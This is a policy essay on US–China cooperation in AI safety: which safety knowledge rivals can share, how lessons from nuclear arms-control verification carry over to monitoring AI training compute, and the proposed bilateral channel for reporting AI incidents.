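Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A shared computing cluster could run safety experiments, but it could also train a harmful model. Evaluations test what a model can do, and testers often need special techniques to bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Explaining such a technique to a rival may also help it get better performance from its own models.

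This example shows where Ding's explanation needs adjusting for AI. An early PAL was simple to explain and revealed little, but a four-word instruction is even simpler and can immediately make a model more capable. For AI, complexity still helps predict how much contact a transfer needs, but it is a poor guide to what the transfer gives away.

The researchers based the study's rankings on their own judgement and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. A vague protocol might rank as low-risk because it changes nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of scientists, draws on the study but is more open to joint testing. It names certain risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, as areas where competitors share an interest. Its predecessor, *The Singapore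 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had already described some safety research as beneficial for developers to share widely.

### What to tell and what to keep back

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let rivals discuss how to look for a danger, but not how to produce it. The table combines suggestions from Bucknall and colleagues, RAND, and Knight and Singer.

| Subject | Share | Keep back |
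|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to organise people who try to make a model misbehave | The prompts that succeed |
| Biology and chemistry | Laboratory security, and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | Knowledge that would help someone make a weapon |
| Safeguards | Content filters and limits on use | Methods that require access to a model's inner workings |
| Incidents | A common definition, and lessons from running reporting schemes | Still to settle: how much to say about each incident, and to whom |
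| Verification | Ways to check claims about models and compute | Sensitive details of chips and data-centre security |
| Protecting models | Common security standards | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and each developer's own defences |

Even within one study, some details may be safe to share and others not. In a laboratory study of biological risk, researchers give an AI model to people with different levels of expertise and measure whether it helps them make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than published literature does. Knight and Singer would let American and Chinese experts discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiment to use, but not how they got the model to help or how much biological knowledge makes the model dangerous.

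Singer (2026) set similar limits in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment article published in May, just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. He wants the government to consult leading AI developers about what is safe to disclose, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. This matters more than it did with PALs, which belonged to the government. He also rejects allowing more US chip exports in return for Chinese safety promises.

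Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander propose in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the two countries share safety information without bargaining. Each side would describe its tests and safeguards without making them depend on what the other did. Chip exports, limits on China's open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. They credit the idea of "parallel" action to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who soon afterwards argued for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). The approach suits rivals who distrust each other, because neither loses anything if the other breaks a promise. But it gives neither side leverage to obtain a safeguard that the other does not already want.

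Terminology should be among the easiest things to share. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests using the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by many governments: misuse, malfunction, and risks to society as a whole. RAND says the United States could also learn from China about reporting accidents, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

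### When a safety method also improves AI

The strongest objection is that much of this knowledge is also useful for building better AI. RAND gives three examples:

- Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, but the same method can train it to follow Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for cyberattacks.
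- Research into how models work internally, meant to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips.

One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. The harm from sharing a method therefore depends on how soon the rival would have found it, and the rival may already have found some tests. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk, and Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his own company's. An American explanation of how to organise such tests would probably teach the laboratory little, though a list of successful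 prompts might teach it more.

RAND mainly recommends avoiding technical cooperation where possible and discussing risk frameworks, red lines and incident reporting instead. Bucknall and colleagues would accept technical cooperation if the research only confirms what both sides already know. Knight and Singer allow technical discussion of safeguards outside the model, such as filters. MacCarthy and Schonander's list is the least cautious. It includes alignment (making models do what people intend), which covers the training method in RAND's first example. They do not explain how to share this work without also helping China build more useful models.

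None of these answers fully removes the fear, which arose with Pakistan, that safety technology will make a rival bolder. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese AI became more reliable, the Chinese army might use it in more weapons, where it could still fail in a crisis. RAND concedes that even some non-technical exchanges could have this effect.

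The danger is smaller for methods that only prevent misuse. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping a terrorist does little to make a military system dependable. Methods that prevent false answers or defective code are riskier to share, because an army wants those improvements too. MacCarthy and Schonander include such failures among their first topics, arguing that they could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. A diplomat could discuss how each country tests for these failures without revealing how its engineers fix them, but the fixes are much of what would make the other country's systems safer.

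## Checking what states declare, from missiles to AI chips

When a government describes its weapons or safety tests to a rival, the rival needs a way to verify the description. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades working out how to do this for nuclear missiles, and researchers are now trying to adapt their methods to the chips that train AI.

### Counting silos from space

Disputes over inspection troubled the Baruch Plan in 1946 and prevented a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept. The treaty they signed that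 year still allowed underground tests, since a ban on those would have required inspectors.

By 1972 satellites had made some limits possible without inspectors. That May, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on long-range missiles. According to the State Department's account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had looked hard for ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory. The agreements relied on "national technical means", which mostly meant satellites. Missile silos are large and cannot move, so each side could count the other's. A similar proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites for the success in 1972.

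Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* adds that neither had to change its existing construction or overhaul practices. This left room for argument, because a roof over a silo could be meant to keep off snow or to hide a new missile.

The two governments took such questions to a Standing Consultative Commission, where their delegates met in private. The Soviets, for example, objected to shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman missile silos. In Washington, a working group studied the intelligence and the president decided whether to raise a suspected violation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. The commission let a government ask for an explanation before making a public accusation,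 but each complaint also revealed something about what that government's satellites could see.

During SALT I, Soviet negotiators avoided giving figures for their own forces, and the talks relied on American estimates. SALT II, signed in 1979, included an agreed list of each side's weapons. A clause in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* required the governments to report changes at every regular session of the commission. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the list was still an important step because a government that states a number can be caught lying about it.

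### Inspectors at one factory

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have used it to study American stealth technology and radar.

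From 1986 the Americans sought narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe a proposal to inspect a single missile factory closely, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Both governments knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they accepted the risk.

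The inspections ended after a set number of years, which limited how much each side could learn. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined declarations with inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), each country could deploy no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The declarations made these few inspections useful. If a state hid extra warheads on 10 of its 100 missiles, inspectors who checked 10 missiles at random would have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

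Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia stopped the required data exchanges, though both sides said they were still observing the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused to join. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

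The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was still no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

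RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that on 16 November the US ambassador to NATO said a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible. Three days later, Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither statement sets limits or provides for inspections.

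Without inspections, a state can still count a rival's silos by satellite, but it can't tell how many warheads are inside each missile. If the rival has 400 missiles that carry one warhead each but have room for three, a cautious planner has to allow for 800 extra warheads.

### How much openness a state can afford

Rivals rarely agree to inspection, which is puzzling if inspection can show whether a state is cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement must be open enough to reveal cheating, but not so open that it helps the inspecting state win a war. Sometimes no arrangement meets both conditions.

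A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 0.2 a year and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 10. Cheating is then worth 0.8 on average. Its rival grants it concessions worth 2 for complying, but the state loses them if the rival catches it cheating or if the weapon appears. It will comply only if cheating carries at least a 40 percent chance of losing them. The rival therefore needs at least a one in three chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded.

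The rival may also be tempted to break the deal. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 6 to the rival, and the value of attacking depends on what its inspectors have learned.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a secret programme | Value of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 5 | The first state cheats |
| Inspectors at one factory | 40% | 5.5 | The deal holds |
| Inspectors anywhere | 90% | 6.5 | The rival attacks |

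The INF negotiators found an arrangement like the one in the middle row, but Iraq and the United States did not after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces and the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspection, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to prove, but the case shows that a state with nothing illegal to hide can have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

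A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Britain still signed treaties limiting battleships, because no country could build one without other countries' spies noticing.

### Why AI is harder to separate from ordinary business

Battleships were easy to limit partly because they didn't look like cargo ships. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also compare how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets the inspectors might see.

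| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites can check limits | Warships: intelligence services can check limits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: states accept close inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: talks failed |

Nuclear fuel plants are hard to judge from outside, but an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Space technology was much harder to deal with. In the anti-satellite weapons talks that began in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was not one.

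Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the same group as anti-satellite weapons, because the same software can serve a bank or an army. Daley is more hopeful about computing hardware. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that needs electricity, cooling and parts from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so its size does not show its purpose.

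### A training run in numbers

Most proposed limits on AI training set a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw about 40 megawatts (MW).

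A data centre built for a 40 MW AI training run would be visible to satellites. But a site the size of the largest AI data centres of 2026 might draw 946 MW, and the same run would use only about 4 percent of that. A rival could see the site without knowing that the run was happening there.

A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. The same run would need about 7,900 chips and 11 MW over a year, or about 4,000 chips and 5.5 MW over two years, though a competitor might build something better in the meantime.

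### What the proposed checks could find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure known chips are used within the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how equipment and staff could help with checking. The table draws mainly on these two studies.

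| Check | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who receives each new chip | Use older chips or divert new ones | Feasible, but needs an agreement |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Use small or disguised sites | Usable now for large sites |
| Power meters | The rhythm of a training run | Make the rhythm irregular | Tested in simulations |
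| On-site inspection | Chips, wiring and whether equipment is off | Refuse entry or work elsewhere | Familiar from arms control, but needs an agreement |
| On-chip reporting | What a chip has been running | Tamper with the chip or its software | Some security features exist; rivals cannot yet rely on them |
| Workload records | False claims about a declared run | Falsify records or use undeclared chips | Still in research |
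| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know about | Rely on a few loyal people | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |

A chip register would track each chip from the factory to a data centre. This is possible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

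A register's weakness is that it is hard to account for chips that already exist. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A single owner with all of these could do about 34 runs like the example at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips mainly because hidden data centres are hard to find.

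Cooling equipment helps to reveal large sites. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a small building. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 0.1 MW the whole data centre fits inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records can show a data centre's steady load day and night, but a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store can have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example.

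Once inspectors know about a site, they could attach a meter to its power supply. Chips training a model together repeat a cycle about once a second, computing intensively and then exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software designed to detect this pattern. In simulations using five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings with no such run, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. With a full day of readings and a much lower false-alarm rate, it detected at least 87 percent of runs even with the best disguise the researchers found.

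In small-scale tests, disguised training also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If the same were true of the 10^26 run, disguising it would raise the number of chips needed from 29,000 to between 56,000 and 106,000.

These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. In their simulation, the main training run also made up nine-tenths of the computing load behind the meter. A run using 4 percent of the power at a 946 MW site would be much harder to detect, so inspectors would probably need separate meters for different parts of the site.

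Human inspectors could count the chips, check that equipment declared idle was switched off, and ask to visit a suspicious building at short notice, but they could not tell what a chip was computing by looking at it. With on-chip reporting, each chip would record its work in a protected log. But China would have to trust chips from American suppliers, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese operators had not tampered with them. Baker and colleagues add that some existing chips might need replacing. Software updates could also make chips report their location, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this as only a supplementary check.

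Workload records let inspectors test a developer's account of a run. The developer would declare the code and data it used, and inspectors would repeat part of the calculation on a computer both sides trusted. They could then compare the computing power needed for the declared work with the amount the site's meters suggested it had used. Researchers still need reliable ways to detect data made up to pass the test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world to give inspectors evidence to compare with the declaration, but it does not address undeclared computers.

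Staff might reveal a site that equipment had missed, since a data centre needs researchers, operators and cooling engineers. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. It is also 18 percent with 200 people if loyalty or fear reduces each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 percent. Whistleblower schemes therefore work best against big projects, which satellites are also most likely to find.

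Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers: on-chip features, devices that read traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the six together would detect it 98 percent of the time. But the first three rely on equipment in or near the chips, so they would help little if inspectors had never found them. The other three together would detect a hidden violation 87.5 percent of the time, and less often if the same secrecy caused all three to fail.

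### What the checks would give away

A rival would learn more from these checks than whether a state was keeping its promise. Daley notes that records of chip use could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are, and which sites do national-security work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because it can also improve espionage. Better analysis makes this problem worse, so a government that hands over data that looks harmless today also has to consider what a rival's AI might learn from it in five years.

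Daley thinks an inspected state should be able to see what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The best model is the INF sensor, which checked one fact about a missile and revealed little else. An AI equivalent might be a sealed meter that showed only whether it had detected a large training run. Nobody has shown that such a device would withstand a determined state, but the two countries could test one together before agreeing on any limit.

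States could also start with warnings instead of a cap. Daley imagines the US and China agreeing to declare large training runs in advance, which would let both keep developing AI while making surprises less likely. He thinks this is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected this would want to hide its lead.

How early inspectors discover a training run also matters. If they discover a 100-day run on day 20, diplomats have 80 days to respond, but by the time the run ends, the developer may already have copied the model. Daley suggests responses such as closer inspection or loss of market access, which are much milder than the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

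### Why a threshold goes out of date

A limit in FLOP becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Nobody can be sure how fast this will happen. The table shows how many chips would be needed to train a model as capable as the original in 100 days, assuming the compute needed halves every year.

| Years after the agreement | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
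|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1,800 | 2.5 MW |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 230 | 0.3 MW |

If the compute needed to match a given model halves every year, then after two years a developer could match the original model with a quarter of the compute, at a site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. If the halving takes two years, reaching that point would take four. Better chips would shorten the time by fitting the same computing power into a smaller site.

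Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would have to watch many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A lower threshold would also cover more ordinary research. The strict limits in existing proposals already range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the same speed as in the example, a run at the lower limit would need about 290 chips, and one at the higher limit about 290,000.

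Even a threshold that kept pace with training methods would miss some advances. Daley points out that some models become more capable when they use more compute to answer a question, without any new training. He therefore treats training compute as a warning sign that governments would have to review as the technology changed. A body like SALT's commission could review it at regular meetings, though each government would probably argue for whichever threshold suited its own industry.

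Another option is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including methods for finding secret projects and monitoring high-risk laboratories. Such a restriction would address the cause of falling thresholds, but inspectors would have to examine the research methods that developers and governments most want to keep secret. A rival that learned those methods could use them to train its own models with less compute.

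## The United States–China talks and the AI incident channel

Limits on AI training would need far more trust than the United States and China have. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Since September 2026, the two governments have pursued a much more modest goal, a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

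### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November, but their officials held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

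Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 put talks back on the agenda. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to start discussions within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state groups, such as criminals and terrorists.

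Karson and Koh, who studied the unanswered hotline calls for the think tank IAPS, believe Anthropic's Mythos model helped change minds in Washington. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic released it only to a limited group. The release appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards the closer oversight of frontier models that it ordered soon afterwards. Chinese specialists were also worried about Mythos.

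Beijing was also worried about AI. Xi had repeatedly called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond to emergencies, and had recently singled out "technological loss of control". China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Karson and Koh think this shared concern is the best protection against bargaining over the channel, because a government that wants the channel for its own safety has less reason to demand concessions for joining.

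### Two accounts of one agreement

Reuters first reported plans for an AI dialogue on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected new American controls to follow.

Bessent made his proposal in New York on 20 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had also been negotiating tariffs that weekend. Xinhua said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI".

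Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of the summit's results late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both governments say they will hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

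The differences between the two lists are small but give some idea of what each government cared about. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI) and says both presidents agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while China expected it "in" November. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and the American list adds that Trump argued for arms control talks with Russia and China together.

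Both texts also leave out Bessent's protocol on keeping AI models from criminals and terrorists. An incident channel is easier to agree on than the protocol because governments can use it to learn about a dangerous release without anyone being obliged to prevent one.

Trump had shown little enthusiasm for going further. Before the summit, he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and said China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

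### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about relations with China. The Straits Times reports that he described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the channel as a direct line for serious incidents. The two sides were due to work out the channel's details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

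The talks don't seem to have got far. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said that both of them thought minimal safeguards were a good thing. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. The result Bessent stressed afterwards was the understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

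As of early December, it is unclear whether the dialogue held the exchange due in November. Either government could count the presidents' conversation as that exchange, but the presidents did not discuss definitions, so they cannot have settled how a duty officer should word a notice. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open or that Trump and Xi plan to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

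### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have agreed that there should be a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but they have not publicly explained how it will work. VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster, asked several American specialists what they expected. The table lists their answers and those of Karson and Koh alongside what officials have said.

| | What officials have said | What specialists suggest |
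|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents"; in Bessent's account, serious ones | A break-in by an AI agent (Triolo); serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
| Staff | No public detail | Technical staff at AI safety institutions or new regulators (Triolo); foreign ministries with technical agencies (Karson and Koh) |
| Content | No public detail | Technical facts, without accusations (Karson and Koh) |
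| Reply time | No public detail | Faster than the military telephone link, which needs 48 hours' notice (Karson and Koh) |

The choice of trigger affects how often the channel would be used and how much each government would have to admit. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan's example is an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose that in one year agents cause 100 minor break-ins and two serious accidents. The duty officers would handle a notice about every six months under Chan's rule and about two a week under Triolo's. Triolo's rule would give them much more practice, but each government would have to admit about 50 times as many failures.

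Triolo points out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about. Each would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which reports to share. Karson and Koh also consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway, because negotiations take time and AI is advancing quickly. That seems right as long as the governments write the domestic rules at the same time, since an early channel could at least carry test messages in the meantime.

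### What each government wants and suspects

Both governments fear criminals using dangerous AI, but they disagree about many other possible dangers. Bessent said Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer can't take it back after discovering that it helps hackers. The same article reports that China's spy chief had warned of threats to political and ideological stability. Beijing might treat a chatbot that spreads criticism of the Communist Party as an incident, but Washington would refuse to. The channel therefore needs a definition of "incident" limited to events both governments would want to stop.

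American officials also worry about theft. US companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Asia Times listed the protection of intellectual property among the main subjects expected at the September summit, but neither government's published lines on AI mention it. Leaving the subject out of the channel makes sense because complaints about distillation are accusations against Chinese companies, and if American officials sent them through the channel, China would have a reason to stop answering it.

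China's main grievance is export controls. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The restrictions support commentators' earlier prediction that Washington would talk about safety while tightening controls, though Washington would probably have tightened them without any talks.

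Each side also misjudges how the other regulates AI, or pretends to because it is useful. Trump told CBS News that "China has no guardrails" apart from what Xi decides, and that he did not want safeguards to put America in second place. AFP points out that Beijing has complex rules on how people may use AI, and that some Chinese companies are deliberately limiting their models' hacking abilities. Exchanging rulebooks would correct some of this with little effort, because both governments already publish most of their rules.

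The two governments may also disagree about who should run the talks. Bessent has led for the United States, and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, handles trade. But China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that political and diplomatic channels should coordinate the relationship. His remarks appear in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a Los Angeles Times supplement that presents the Chinese official view. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired an earlier AI dialogue with Britain.

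Bessent has been effective at reaching agreements because he negotiates directly with He and has Trump's support. Keeping the channel under the Treasury would still be risky, because its managers would also be negotiating tariffs, and either side could be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent described US–China relations as defined by the relationship between Trump and Xi, but an incident channel ought to work even when the two presidents are not speaking.

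Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it unlikely to accept limits. McGuire does think talks could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

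The Shenzhen meeting fits his prediction so far. But his doubts apply much more to a treaty than to an incident channel, which limits nobody's technology. Chan notes that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks. If that confidence faded, Trump might resist even a modest channel, particularly one that revealed American failures.

Those failures are a sensitive subject because most of the known incidents come from American laboratories. Chan says Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Suppose American and Chinese companies each have ten incidents in a year, but the American companies report eight and the Chinese companies report two. The United States would then send four times as many notices as China. American officials might conclude that China was hiding incidents, and Chinese officials might conclude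 that American AI was more dangerous. The two sides could reduce this problem by also comparing how their companies detect and report incidents.

### The IAPS design

Karson and Koh published a provisional design for an AI incident channel soon after the Beijing summit, four months before the United States and China agreed to build one. The proposed channel would connect only those two countries, because they lead in frontier AI and because each additional member would bring its own political demands. Other countries would get no warning from it, even though an American or Chinese AI agent could break into systems anywhere.

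Participation in the channel would be voluntary, and its messages would not commit either government to act. Either could therefore stay silent about its worst accidents, but a binding rule might not help much. The 1971 accidents agreement was binding, and Moscow still kept the false alarm of 1983 secret. Washington and Beijing can set up a voluntary channel sooner than a binding one, and neither has to fear that the other will punish it for a missed report.

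Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange routine messages so that the channel is ready in an emergency. A fault that can develop on any day would go unnoticed for six months on average if officials tested the line once a year, but for only about three and a half days if they exchanged messages every week. Regular contact would also teach the staff each other's technical vocabulary. The two sides could base a standard form on existing ones, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents.

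Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. CAISI tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main American laboratories, so it has contacts there. The two agencies could share an "AI Risk Reduction Center", with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, whereas the nuclear centre's deputy is a senior military officer.

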